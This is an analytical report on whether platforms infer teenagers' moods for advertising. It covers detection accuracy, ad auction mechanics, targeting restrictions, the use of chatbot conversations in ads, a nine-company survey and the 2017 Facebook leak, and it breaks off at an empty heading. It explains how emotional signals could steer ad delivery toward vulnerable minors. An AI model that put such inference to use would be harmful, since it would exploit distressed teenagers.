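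Recent results for detecting depression range from about the 2018 level to well above it, depending on the kind of writing. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* reports AUCs of about 0.7 for patients' answers to a sentence-completion test. One model missed a depressed patient who was trying to present a positive self-image and another who answered superficially. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a review, reports that a model with no special training had a sensitivity of 92.9% on personal diaries. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 84.4%, which implies a specificity of about 76%. People are probably more open in a diary than on a social media page their classmates can see.

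Many of the models in these studies were small, and others are old by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models should handle context better, but they still can't infer a feeling that nothing in the text or other data reveals.

### Why teenagers are harder to read

Little of this evidence comes from teenagers. Kross and colleagues studied young adults, and Li and colleagues recruited nobody under 18. Reddit users write under pseudonyms, so the ages of the people who wrote the posts in *Fluent but Unfeeling* are unknown. Applying the published figures to 14-year-olds assumes that they write about their feelings as adults do.

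Slang can make mood inference less accurate, and the problem grows as training data ages. The newest comments in the GoEmotions dataset date from 2019, when someone who is 14 in 2026 was about seven, so a classifier trained on them has no examples of slang coined since then. General language models are trained on more recent text, but that may also lack a word that spread through one school last month.

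Irony causes a different problem, because software can misread a post even when every word is familiar. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I love morning classes", which could be sincere or sarcastic. A reader who knows that the writer never wakes before ten would recognise the sarcasm. Much teenage humour is of this type, and some of it does the opposite, exaggerating despair over something minor like a lost phone charger. Software that interprets this despair literally will overestimate distress among teenagers who joke this way.

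Mood is even harder to infer from private jokes. If a boy posts a photo of a traffic cone with the caption "never again", his five closest friends know whether he means a funny evening or the night his bike was stolen, but anyone else can tell almost nothing about his mood. Bagdon and colleagues found that the readers who understood the event best scored about 80% higher than those who understood it least, which suggests how much missing context reduces accuracy.

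Dialect can reverse the apparent mood of a post. In Scots, "greeting" means crying, but if a girl in Glasgow writes that she was "greeting all night", software developed mainly on standard English may take this to mean she was welcoming people. Errors like this repeatedly affect the same groups of young people, so averaging over more posts won't remove them.

Readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better than those who did not, by 0.04 in F1. Telling the language models the writer's age, gender and race improved their results by a statistically significant but practically tiny amount. A label such as "aged 15" is probably a poor substitute for knowing the person.

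Platforms might infer mood considerably more accurately than researchers have in published studies, for teenagers as well as adults, because they have more context. Researchers usually see a handful of posts, while a platform may have years of someone's activity, friends' replies and the video that prompted a joke. Nobody outside the company can check this, because it would require both the platform's data and the teenagers' own reports of their moods.

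### The dispute over faces

Teenagers also post many pictures of themselves, and several companies have sold software that claims to detect emotions in faces. Psychologists have disagreed for years about whether that is possible.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It examined whether people reliably make the expected face when they feel an emotion, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the answers hold across situations and cultures. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but the review concluded that the link is too loose to diagnose an emotion from a face. In the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, the reviewers said, "It is not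 possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile". Lisa Feldman Barrett, the lead author, told The Times in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. Software that looked for scowls would therefore miss about three in four angry people, and it would also flag people who were concentrating or confused.

Part of the confusion comes from software that detects facial muscle movements, such as a lowered brow, rather than moods. On well-lit, frontal, posed pictures, these programs can match expert human coders more than 90% of the time. Barrett and colleagues report that on everyday images, accuracy fell below 83% and F1 below 0.65. These figures measure only the detection of movements, and inferring anger from a lowered brow adds further errors.

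The strongest replies come from researchers who think the older experiments were too small and covered too few emotions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes an experiment in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos and reported what they felt. They described at least 21 distinct kinds of experience. For each video, the viewers' average facial movements predicted their average experience with what the researchers call remarkable accuracy. Facial movements varied a lot between individuals, but partly because people felt different things, so variation alone does not show that faces are uninformative.

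*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression had closely similar meanings across cultures. The 21 include sadness, boredom and distress, but not embarrassment, which might matter most for a deleted selfie. Like agreement among readers of a post, agreement about what a face means may not match what the person in the picture feels.

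The two camps disagree more about what to do with the data than about the data itself. The average response of many viewers to one video can be highly predictable even when guesses about a single viewer are poor. Barrett objects mainly to guesses about one person, while the large experiments mainly support predictions of the average. Neither side has an independent test of what someone feels. Barrett and colleagues point out that self-reports, the usual standard, depend on people being aware of their feelings and able to put them into words, and that no bodily measurement reliably identifies a particular emotion.

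The sceptics have the better case on selfies. The people in the video experiment were reacting to something, whereas a girl taking a selfie composes her face for an audience and may take 20 pictures before she likes one.

### What an inaccurate system is worth

To work out how many flagged people are in low mood, one has to know how common low mood is, as well as the sensitivity and specificity of the inference.

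If 5% of one million teenagers are in low mood on a given evening, a system with a sensitivity of 70% would flag 35,000 of those 50,000 and miss 15,000. If its specificity is 80%, it would also wrongly flag 190,000 of the other 950,000. About 16% of the 225,000 teenagers it flags would be in low mood.

Yet low mood is 3.1 times as common among the flagged teenagers (16%) as in the population as a whole (5%). Marketers call this ratio lift. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

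| Assumptions | Flagged | In low mood | Share | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 70%, specificity 80%, 5% in low mood | 225,000 | 35,000 | 16% | 3.1 |
| AUC of 0.70, specificity 80%, 5% in low mood | 213,000 | 23,000 | 11% | 2.2 |
| Sensitivity 93%, specificity 76%, as for the diaries | 275,000 | 46,000 | 17% | 3.4 |
| Sensitivity 70%, specificity 80%, 20% in low mood | 300,000 | 140,000 | 47% | 2.3 |

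The row with an AUC of 0.70 is closest to the results for Facebook language. Its sensitivity of about 46% is based on the assumption that scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups. The 5% rate of low mood in the diary row is also an assumption. The last row could describe the week before exams. The system is no better there than in the first row, but nearly half of the people it flags are in low mood because low mood is more common.

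An advertiser's gain depends on how strongly mood affects buying, so a lift of 3.1 in low mood does not mean 3.1 times the sales. Suppose that 1% of teenagers who are not in low mood buy a concealer after seeing the ad, and 2% of those in low mood do. The flagged group then buys at a rate of 1.16%, compared with 1.05% for teenagers in general, a gain of 10%. If low mood multiplied the rate by five, the gain would be 35%. For a brand that pays for millions of views, even 10% is worth having, provided that the signal costs little and adds to what the platform already knows from age, gender and past purchases.

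Showing an ad to a cheerful teenager by mistake costs the advertiser only a fraction of a cent. The same list would work poorly for a suicide-prevention team, whose staff would have to contact more than six teenagers for each one they found in low mood, and would still miss 15,000 others in low mood.

A high error rate also does not make the practice harmless. In the first row, 35,000 unhappy teenagers see an ad chosen for unhappy teenagers, on an evening when it may affect them most. Another 190,000 see it because the software misjudged their mood, and an ad that plays on insecurity may still affect someone who felt fine before seeing it.

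## How a mood signal reaches ad delivery

Meta holds an auction whenever someone is eligible to see an ad. An estimate of the girl's mood, right or wrong, changes which ad she sees only if it changes the result of that auction.

### The auction

The highest bidder does not always win. Power Digital, a marketing agency, gives the formula that decides the winner:

total value = bid × predicted action rate + quality

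The bid is an amount per result, such as a purchase. Meta calls the predicted action rate the "estimated action rate". Marin Software's *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook* describes quality as a score drawn from many sources, including how often people hide the ad.

Suppose a beauty brand and a game company with equal quality scores compete for the same ad slot on the girl's screen. The numbers in this example are invented.

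| Ad | Bid | Predicted action rate | Value of one showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | $5 per install | 0.25% | 1.25 cents |
| Beauty, ordinary evening | $10 per purchase | 0.10% | 1.00 cent |
| Beauty, after the deleted photo | $10 per purchase | 0.15% | 1.50 cents |

Suppose a girl usually sees an ad for a game. One evening she deletes her selfie and spends half an hour on videos about skin and weight. The model raises its estimate of the chance that she will buy concealer from 0.10% to 0.15%, and a beauty ad wins the auction instead. This can happen without the brand asking to reach unhappy girls or any database containing a label such as "insecure".

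The beauty ad beats the game ad once its predicted rate passes 0.125%. If the videos alone had raised the rate to 0.14%, the beauty ad would have won without the deletion.

A weak signal changes the outcome of an auction only when the auction is close. In an earlier example, an inaccurate list of teenagers in low mood raised sales by 10%. Here a 10% rise would make the beauty ad worth 1.1 cents, too little to beat the game ad but enough to beat a rival ad worth 1.05 cents. A teenager who scrolls for hours sets off many auctions, so some will be close.

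The quality score can work against an upsetting ad. If the game's quality score were higher by the equivalent of 0.3 cents, its ad would be worth 1.55 cents and would win even after the deletion. But this depends on people hiding ads that upset them, and a girl who feels ugly may study the concealer ad instead.

In practice the brand may never choose the $10. Meta usually sets bids itself, aiming for the most results within the advertiser's budget, according to *How to Win the Meta Ad Auction*, a guide by the advertising consultant Jon Loomer. He adds that the estimated action rate draws on the kinds of content a person has engaged with before, who posted it and its format. Meta tells developers that it combines the bidding strategy, the bid and the probability of the desired result into an "effective bid". This is meant to win auctions only when the person is likely to do what the advertiser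 wants.

Other companies use similar inputs to rank ads. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists bids, campaign goals and a quality score.

Mood can affect who is eligible to see an ad, how much an advertiser bids at a given hour, which slots the advertiser wants, or the predicted action rate.

### Mood segments

In the most direct route, a company scores users for low mood, puts everyone above a threshold on a list, which marketers call a segment, and sells advertisers access to it. The beauty brand would choose "feeling insecure" from a menu, and the girl would become eligible for the ad because her deletion put her on the list.

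This route should leave the clearest evidence, because someone has to name each segment and tell buyers it exists. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a study published by the Center for Digital Democracy, a Washington advocacy group, cites data sheets from Oracle's former advertising business, which closed in 2024. The sheets list segments including "Teen Buyers" and "Dieting & Weight Loss".

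An advertiser could use a segment of people who read about dieting as a rough substitute for mood data, because it may include a higher proportion of unhappy teenagers than the general population. But the segment would also include many people who are dieting cheerfully, and it would not change when one of its members had a bad evening.

### Timing based on group research

Advertisers learn from group-level reports when a population tends to feel low. Suppose a platform's researchers notice that teenage girls' posts turn gloomy on Sunday evenings, and its sales staff mention this to the beauty brand. The brand raises its bid from $10 to $13 on Sundays. For a girl whose predicted action rate is still 0.10%, the ad is now worth 1.3 cents and beats the game's ad.

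Here mood changes the bid but not the prediction. A 2017 Facebook document about young Australians, discussed in the next section, made this route famous.

Limits on targeting barely affect ads timed to an age group's likely mood, because the brand chooses only the age group and the hour. A platform could refuse to produce or share research on when young people feel stressed, but the brand could still look up when exams begin.

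### The tone of the surroundings

Contextual advertising is technically the easiest route. Software only has to judge the tone of a video, and the same score applies to every viewer. Advertisers can then pay more for the slots next to sad videos or avoid those slots.

On a personalised feed such an ad can still follow the girl's mood, since her own viewing brought her the break-up videos.

Companies also measure how ads make viewers feel. Kopp describes TikTok's partnership with the research firms Neurons Inc. and MediaScience, which uses eye tracking, heart rate and measures of attention derived from brain activity. These measurements require volunteers wearing equipment, so advertisers can use them to learn which scenes hold people's attention, but not how a teenager feels while using a phone at home. Kopp also writes that the signals feed models that predict which users will react most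 strongly, and cites TikTok's page about Focused View, an ad product sold on the basis of emotional engagement. That product page is weak evidence for how TikTok models individual users.

In April 2025 Unilever's Hellmann's mayonnaise launched "Hungry Games" in Brazil with FURIA, an e-sports organisation. The campaign openly uses inferred feelings and bypasses the ad auction. Its software watches a player's face through a webcam for yawns, tired eyes, irritability and stress, and tells the player when to eat. Players streamed it on Twitch, where about 11% of users are 13 to 17. Kopp warns that this description comes from Unilever's own announcements and that no independent technical review is available, so outsiders cannot tell how well the software distinguishes hunger from boredom.

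### Delivery that learns the pattern

In the last route, no person has to think about mood. The beauty brand sets purchases as the campaign's goal and leaves ad delivery to the platform.

Suppose the platform shows the ad 10,000 times and records ten purchases, a rate of 0.10%. Of those showings, 2,000 went to people who had watched several appearance videos that evening, and they made six of the purchases, a rate of 0.30%. The other 8,000 showings led to four purchases, or 0.05%. Once the model updates its predictions, a bid of $10 per purchase makes a showing worth 3 cents in the first group and half a cent in the second, so the budget moves towards the first group. Six purchases are too few to prove much, but a large platform can combine data from many ads.

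The budget has moved towards the people who watch more of those videos. They could be people who feel bad about their looks or people who enjoy makeup, and the purchase data would look the same either way.

Reset Australia's *Facebook still misusing young people's data* gives the example of an energy drinks company that wants to reach stressed students. The company cannot ask Facebook for them, but the campaign group argues that "you can trust their AI ad delivery system will" find them. This prediction is plausible, but the group did not test it with energy drinks.

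Better evidence comes from audits of ad delivery by race and gender. As Kopp recounts, *Discrimination through optimization* found that Facebook's system skewed the delivery of job and housing ads by gender and race, though the advertisers had not requested this. A 2024 audit by researchers at Princeton found that Meta showed ads for public colleges disproportionately to White users and ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users, even with neutral targeting. Ad delivery can therefore vary with a trait that no advertiser selected.

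Ad delivery would be much harder to audit by mood than by race. In some American states, researchers can learn the race of many adults from public voter records, then count who received an ad. There are no such records of mood, so an audit would need volunteers who report their moods through the day and let researchers record the ads they see. A platform's own staff could audit delivery far more easily.

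Two features of current systems make the evidence still harder to collect. First, they predict how individuals will respond. In November 2025, Meta's engineers described a model called GEM, which Kopp summarises as predicting which ad a given person is most likely to respond to in the moment. Second, they work quickly. Kopp notes that a system can classify someone during a session, choose the ad and discard the classification without writing it to a profile. A regulator who later searched the girl's stored record for "low mood" might find nothing, even if her mood had determined which ad won the auction.

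### What platforms removed for teenagers

Several companies have restricted how advertisers can target teenagers. Facebook announced changes to young people's accounts on 27 July 2021 (Facebook, 2021). According to Latin Post's *Facebook Allegedly Still Harvesting Teen Users Data for Ads Targeting* (2021), advertisers could then target teenagers only by age, gender and location. Google announced in August 2021 that it would block targeting based on the age, gender or interests of people under 18. The later changes in the table are from Kopp's survey.

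| Company and date | What advertisers can still select for under-18s |
|---|---|
| Meta, from July 2021 | age, gender, location |
| Google, announced August 2021 | neither age, gender nor interests |
| Meta, from February 2023 | age, location |
| TikTok in the EU and UK, from 2023 | no personalised ads for ages 13 to 17 |
| TikTok in the United States, from 2024 | broad settings such as location, language and device |

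Before July 2021, a beauty brand could target Facebook ads to girls aged 13 to 17 who were interested in makeup. Afterwards, it could target girls of that age in one state, but not by interest. The auction still determines which of them see the ad, and the girls with the highest predicted action rates are likely to be the ones interested in makeup, so the brand reaches much the same people. A restriction on targeting therefore doesn't affect delivery unless it also restricts the data used for prediction.

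Some of the restrictions go further. TikTok's European rule covers the ads a teenager receives, while its American rule covers the settings an advertiser can choose. Meta's 2023 change is harder to classify. According to Kopp's notes, it removed gender and in-app activity, leaving age and location. If Meta also applies the change to the predicted action rate, the deleted selfie in this section's opening example cannot raise the beauty ad's estimate for anyone Meta knows to be under 18. If Meta applies it only to advertisers' options, the selfie can still raise that estimate.

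Outsiders could test this by setting up many pairs of accounts registered to 14-year-olds, having one account in each pair watch videos about appearance, and comparing the ads the two accounts receive. A consistent difference would show that in-app activity still affects delivery. A single pair would not be enough, because even identical accounts receive different ads.

Even under the strict reading, ad delivery can reflect mood to some extent. A system that uses only a user's age, location and the time of day can still learn that 14-year-olds in one state buy more concealer on Sunday nights.

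None of these limits protects a 14-year-old whose account says she is 20.

### The 2021 tests

Campaigners soon challenged Facebook's first set of limits. Reset Australia had already criticised the company that spring in *Profiling Children for Advertising* (Williams, McIntosh and Farthing, 2021), which described how Facebook built and marketed profiles of young people. Of the 400 young Facebook users surveyed for the report, 65.2% disapproved of being profiled for advertising or had concerns about it.

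On 16 November 2021, a coalition of 47 groups published an analysis by Elena Yi-Ching Ho and Rys Farthing of Reset Australia. Global Action Plan's *International campaign accuses Facebook of misleading public about its surveillance ads* reports the main finding, that two of Facebook's tracking tools were still operating on teenagers' accounts. One was the Pixel, code that websites install to report visits and purchases to Facebook, and the other was a similar kit for apps.

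Suppose a 15-year-old looks at trainers in an online shop that uses the Pixel. The page reports the visit to Facebook, which can match it to his account. The analysis found that Facebook kept receiving such reports after the July announcement. The groups concluded from this that teenagers were still getting ads personalised to their interests. Fairplay (2021), a children's advocacy group in the coalition, said that Facebook's algorithm can target teens even though advertisers may no longer be able to.

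In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that Fairplay published, the groups wrote that replacing advertisers' choices with "optimization selected by a machine learning delivery system" was not a demonstrable improvement for children. They accused Facebook of misleading the public and the US Senate by saying that it now had "very limited advertising to young people".

Facebook rejected the conclusion, saying it did not use data from advertisers' and partners' websites and apps to personalise ads for people under 18. It said such data appeared in its transparency tools only because teenagers visit sites and apps that use its business software.

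The tests showed that Facebook was receiving the data, but not that its delivery system used the data for teenagers. Campaigners inferred that it did, the company denied it, and the question remains unresolved. The company's reply covered only outside websites and apps, not activity inside Instagram such as deleting a selfie or watching half an hour of skincare videos. Meta's 2023 change was the first to address that activity. Neither the tests nor the reply dealt with mood.

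### Chatbots as a source of signals

People tell chatbots things that an advertiser would otherwise have to guess from how they scroll. According to Kopp, 64% of American teenagers have used an AI chatbot and 30% use one daily. An advertiser can interpret a message such as "I hate how my skin looks in photos" without knowing how the user usually behaves or how quickly the signal goes out of date, and the message also suggests a product category, skincare.

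Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's typed and spoken conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise posts and ads. Meta says it excludes religion, politics, health and sexual orientation. American users cannot opt out. As of June 2026, Meta showed no ads inside the chats. A conversation would instead influence the ad auction, for example by raising the predicted action rate for skincare ads the next time the user opened Instagram.

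Excluding health topics does not settle whether feelings are excluded too. A conversation about depression presumably counts as health, but a complaint about spots might count as health, beauty, or both. Whether an advertiser benefits depends on which label Meta's software assigns.

The Center for Digital Democracy's *AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* (2026) reports that Meta says it does not apply this personalisation to users it knows to be under 18. That exclusion again does not cover the 14-year-old registered as 20, and this time the material used for personalisation includes her private conversations.

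OpenAI instead put ads in the chatbot itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). The company began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for users of its free and cheapest paid plans.

*Ads in ChatGPT* sets out OpenAI's current terms. Labelled ads appear below the answer, and OpenAI says they don't influence it. The system uses the context and intent of the current conversation to choose ads. If a user has personalisation switched on, it can also use past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads. With personalisation off, users still see ads based on the current conversation. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, and never see the chats.

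OpenAI says it shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. To identify them, it says it uses the age on the account and, where available, a model that predicts age. The model considers how long the account has existed, when the person uses it and what they generally talk about. When OpenAI announced the rule in January, it said the rule would apply "during our test", and Kopp objected that it might lapse afterwards. The current terms omit that phrase but still call the advertising a test.

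OpenAI also refers to ads in "logged-out experiences", which it says are suitable for all audiences. A 14-year-old who uses ChatGPT without logging in has no account from which to read or predict her age. Because the rule applies to accounts, she may still see ads, though there should be no saved chats to personalise them.

The other rule keeps ads away from sensitive subjects, including personal health, mental health and politics. OpenAI has narrowed it since the launch. According to *OpenAI Ads Policy* (2026), a guide by the marketing firm Abmatic AI, OpenAI ended the automatic block on medical, legal and financial conversations in April, and approved advertisers can now apply to advertise in them. Conversations about mental health that involve emotional vulnerability remain closed to ads. Search Engine Journal reports that a July update specified which health and finance categories qualify,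 but that the February announcement still describes the older, broader exclusion.

To enforce this rule, OpenAI needs software that detects when someone is emotionally vulnerable. In principle, the same software could block ads at those moments or trigger them, depending on the company's policy. Some vulnerable users are also harder to detect than others. "I want to disappear" is easy to recognise as a sign of distress, but "Which foundation hides the most" looks like a shopping question, whatever the person typing it feels.

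Nobody has published a test of how well the exclusion works for distressed users. The analytics firm SE Ranking ran 50,006 shopping-style prompts, sorted by industry, in the United States in July 2026, and 12,974 of them, about 26%, returned an ad. Because the prompts were commercial, the result is weak evidence about personal conversations.

Brands have also started to run their own chatbots. In April 2026 Fenty Beauty launched an adviser inside WhatsApp, meant to feel "like a text from a friend", which recommends products to people who describe their skin. That month Snapchat introduced brand-run agents that appear in the user's chat list like any other contact, with a small grey "Ad" label. A teenager who told one of these agents that she felt ugly would be telling the advertiser directly, so her mood would not have to be inferred for an ad auction.

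Agents that act for the user add another kind of record. Amazon's shopping assistant can watch a product and buy it when its price falls to a target, and it uses the customer's purchases, browsing and past conversations to personalise suggestions. These records show what someone wanted and when. Meta's personal agent, Muse, arrived after Kopp's survey ended, so the survey does not cover whether Muse's records reach Meta's advertising system.

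### The survey of nine companies

Kopp's study looked at the AI products and advertising of nine companies between April and June 2026. Two sets of tables record what each company does with chat data and what its systems can do to a young user. The tables rate the strength of the evidence and separate entries supported by company documents from those that rest on marketing blogs, lawsuits or Kopp's own reasoning.

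| Company | Company statements or documents | Inference or outside accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Chats with Meta AI personalise ads; recognised minors get ads based on age and location | Its Advantage+ ad system draws on anonymised chat signals and improves returns by 18% (a marketing firm's blog) |
| OpenAI | Ads use the current chat and, if switched on, past chats; no ads on accounts identified as under 18 | It may sort users into reusable commercial groups |
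| Google | Ads appear in its AI search; it says chats in the Gemini app do not affect ads | Gemini may contribute to the profiles behind Google's other ads |
| Microsoft | Copilot shows ads based on the whole conversation; minors' accounts get no personalised ads but may get others | Copilot chats may place users in audience groups |
| Amazon | Its assistant includes sponsored products and uses shopping history | It infers price sensitivity and buyer types (guides for sellers) |
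| Snap | Data from its My AI chatbot may personalise ads; brands can run chat agents | Its design exploits young users (a lawsuit by the state of Utah) |
| xAI | X has announced that Grok will help to target its ads | What Grok's chats contribute is undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Its chatbot Claude carries no ads, and chats do not feed advertising | None relevant to ads |
| TikTok | Automated ad delivery; limits on ads to teenagers | Laboratory measures of emotion feed predictions about users |

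The company statements in the left-hand column don't prove what the companies do. A company's statement that it uses chat data is good evidence that it does, because companies have little reason to invent an unpopular practice. Claims to protect minors need outside verification, and no outside party has audited OpenAI's age prediction.

According to the Center's summary of the survey, seven of the nine companies are "confirmed or likely" to put ads in AI chats, use chats to target ads elsewhere, or both. Kopp rates the evidence on chat data as high for Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and medium for Google, Snap and xAI.

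The Center for Digital Democracy also calls the capacity to infer who young users are, sort them into groups and optimise against them in real time "nearly universal". Kopp's ratings support this best for real-time optimisation, which is rated as documented in seven of ten entries (Amazon has two, one for its voice products). Sorting users into commercial groups is rated as documented only for Meta and TikTok, with five other entries rated "likely", two "unclear" and Anthropic's "no".

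No entry rates whether a company infers mood, but Kopp writes that no platform has voluntarily restricted emotional inference for commercial purposes. OpenAI's mental-health rule comes closest to such a restriction, but it limits where ads appear rather than what the software may infer.

According to the survey, the girl could look up the interests Meta has assigned to her on Instagram and tap "Why am I seeing this ad?" under the concealer ad. Kopp found no place where Meta would tell her or her parents which group its system had put her in when it predicted that she would buy.

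## What is known about Facebook and teenagers' moods

On 1 May 2017 the newspaper The Australian described a confidential Facebook document about the feelings of young people in Australia and New Zealand. Later accusations that Facebook sold access to unhappy teenagers, including much of what Wynn-Williams told the US Senate in 2025, rely heavily on it. The newspaper did not publish the document, as Boing Boing (2017) noted the same day, so outsiders know its 23 pages only through the quotations and paraphrases of one reporter, Darren Davidson, and through what Facebook said in reply.

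### The leaked document

Davidson told Harvey (2025), in *How Facebook monetises teen misery*, a podcast from the same newspaper, that he was working on other stories about Facebook's advertising business when a source gave him a batch of documents. This one was at the back, and the source had not thought much of it until Davidson pointed out what it contained. He says he verified the documents.

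Two senior executives at Facebook's Australian business, David Fernandez and Andy Sinn, prepared the presentation for one of the country's four biggest banks, which is not named, according to The Australian's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (2017). The pages were labelled "Confidential: Internal Only", but the two executives described the mood data as "shareable under non-disclosure agreement only", so they apparently expected selected clients to see it.

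The presentation covered 6.4 million people in three groups: 1.9 million high-school students (average age 16), 1.5 million tertiary students (average age 21) and 3 million young workers (average age 26). The Australian's article opened with children as young as 14, and Wynn-Williams later described the document as an offer to target 13- to 17-year-olds, but most of the people it covered were adults, and their overall average age was about 22. The newspaper calls the 6.4 million a database that Facebook had built. They could be the people whose posts were analysed, or only the audience that the bank could reach with ads.

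An internal Facebook document leaked in 2017 stated that the company could work out when young people felt stressed, defeated, overwhelmed, anxious, nervous, stupid, silly, useless or like a failure. Its best-known phrase is "moments when young people need a confidence boost". Other moments sound more like product categories, such as "looking good and body confidence" and "working out & losing weight". Image-recognition software could also show advertisers how people depicted occasions such as mealtimes on Instagram.

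The moods young people expressed also tended to follow a weekly pattern, with anticipation early in the week and reflection at the weekend. The document described Monday to Thursday as a time for building confidence. A bank could use this pattern without knowing anything about any individual student, for example by advertising a first credit card on Tuesdays.

The most serious claims are in Davidson's own words, not quoted from the document. He wrote that Facebook detected these feelings by monitoring posts, pictures, interactions and internet activity in real time, and that it allowed advertisers to target young people at their most vulnerable. None of the fragments he quoted describes a setting an advertiser could select or a way to reach a particular unhappy teenager, and those about the week describe averages. The rest of the 23 pages may contain more, and publishing them would probably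 show whether Fernandez and Sinn were promising the bank live detection or a report on how young people feel in a typical week.

### Facebook's answer

Facebook sent the first of its two replies to The Australian over the weekend before publication. A spokeswoman said the company had opened an investigation "to understand the process failure" and would take disciplinary action as appropriate. She said the data was aggregated and contained no personally identifiable information, and that the project seemed to have skipped the rigorous review Facebook normally gave research on young people's emotions. The company would not say whether it did similar work in other countries. The Australian reported that Facebook had apologised and admitted it was wrong to target children in this way, but in the words the newspaper quoted, Facebook admitted only to a failure of process.

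The second statement became Facebook's lasting position. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), Facebook called the article's premise misleading and said it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves on Facebook, that nobody had ever used the analysis to target ads, and that the data was anonymous and aggregated. Facebook repeated that the research had not followed its review process, said it was looking into the details, and acknowledged that it had shared the research with an advertiser. Unlike the first statement, this one did not mention discipline.

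Even if all of that is true, Facebook had still analysed the feelings that young people, including teenagers, expressed, and shown the findings to a bank that might buy ads. But the document would not show that the bank could pick out a sad 15-year-old, that it bought any ads because of the presentation, or that the scores were right.

The denial also does not rule out every use of the research. After seeing the presentation, the bank could have booked more ads from Monday to Thursday, choosing only an age range and the days. Facebook might not have known why the bank preferred those days, so it could have said in good faith that nobody had used the research for targeting. Its statement about tools also does not cover delivery systems that learn a link between mood and clicks on their own.

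The Australian said the practice appeared to breach an Australian advertising code, which requires a parent's consent before anyone collects or discloses the personal information of a child aged 14 or younger. The code defines personal information as information that could identify the child. If the bank saw only averages, that part of the accusation is weak.

A sales presentation is also a poor guide to what software can do. The Conversation pointed out at the time that programs misread ambiguous posts, that Facebook was failing to catch even abusive and violent ones, and that many profiles contained false information. Misread posts and false profiles are good reasons to doubt any claim about one teenager. They matter less for a claim about the typical week of millions of people, because many of the individual errors average out. Facebook's failure to catch abusive and violent posts is a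 weaker objection, because a company can miss particular posts and still estimate a weekly average.

Hilary Souter, chief executive of New Zealand's Advertising Standards Authority, told RNZ's *What’s on your mind?* (2017) that the authority could look into ads aimed at young people, and that anyone worried should take a screenshot and complain. A screenshot would show that a girl had received a weight-loss ad, but not why she had received it.

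### What Wynn-Williams alleges

Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked at Facebook from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out in March 2025. Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that barred her from promoting it, because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 April.

She writes in the book that when Davidson asked for comment, Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's vice president for global public policy, wanted to deny the practice clearly, but colleagues told him they could not. She calls the second statement "a flat out lie".

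Staff text messages support part of this account. Grassley (2025), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted them in a letter of 16 April to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In one exchange about the article, Kaplan asked whether the company "can't confirm that we don't target" people on the basis of insecurity or how they feel. Rob Sherman, then the deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

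Sherman may have known that advertisers were reaching people by mood, or only that nobody could rule it out, because advertisers choose among many interests and software picks who sees each ad. Either way, Kaplan had asked whether Facebook targeted people by their feelings, and the company publicly denied only that it offered tools for doing so. Few readers in 2017 would have noticed that this denial was narrower.

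In another exchange, an employee mentioned a list of research topics that included young mothers and their emotional state, and worried about a slippery slope because there was "some level of [behavioral] targeting". At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley presented the messages as proof of a programme to advertise to people in emotional distress, and Wynn-Williams agreed. But behavioural targeting is the common practice of choosing ads based on what people do, and the quoted messages do not establish that anyone used the research on mothers for it.

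Her testimony went beyond the leaked document. According to the transcript that Lima-Strong published, she said Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless, helpless or like a failure, and told advertisers that this was a good time to show them an ad. By her account, if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, that was treated as a good time to try to sell her a beauty product. She also said the company used teenage girls' worries about their bodies to target them with weight-loss ads.

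Some of these allegations have more support than others. The one about feelings of failure matches what The Australian reported, and the one about weight loss corresponds to the moment labelled "working out & losing weight". The newspaper's report does not mention deleted photos. Wynn-Williams cited no document about deletions at the hearing and named no advertiser or campaign.

Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the same hearing that a document she had given the subcommittee showed Facebook's advertising division developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers. If he was right, the document comes closer to contradicting the company's denial than the messages do, though Facebook could have developed the tools without ever offering them. Blumenthal did not quote from the document or date it, and he may have been describing the 2017 presentation.

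Wynn-Williams worked in policy, not ad sales, so her knowledge of emotional targeting may be second-hand. In a passage from her book that Harvey's podcast includes, she says that she first heard of the matter from Davidson's enquiry and that the policy team in Australia hadn't known about it either. Yet in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), her written answers to Senator Cory Booker, she calls emotional targeting widespread throughout her years at the company. These statements can both be true if she learned afterwards how long it had been going on, but she does not explain who told her or which records she saw. She testified under oath, which makes her account more credible, but she is also in a bitter legal dispute with Meta. When Hawley asked whether Facebook had stopped, she answered, "Not to my knowledge". She left in 2017, so her answer is little evidence about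 later years.

Booker had asked how emotional targeting worked. She described a system that infers people's emotional states from posts they have written or deleted, photos, comments, private conversations, activity elsewhere on the internet and records from data brokers. She wrote that Meta then sells advertisers access to those people, and that it did so systematically with fragile teenagers. Her footnotes to this account cite one piece of marketing research and one patent application.

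### The marketing study and the patent

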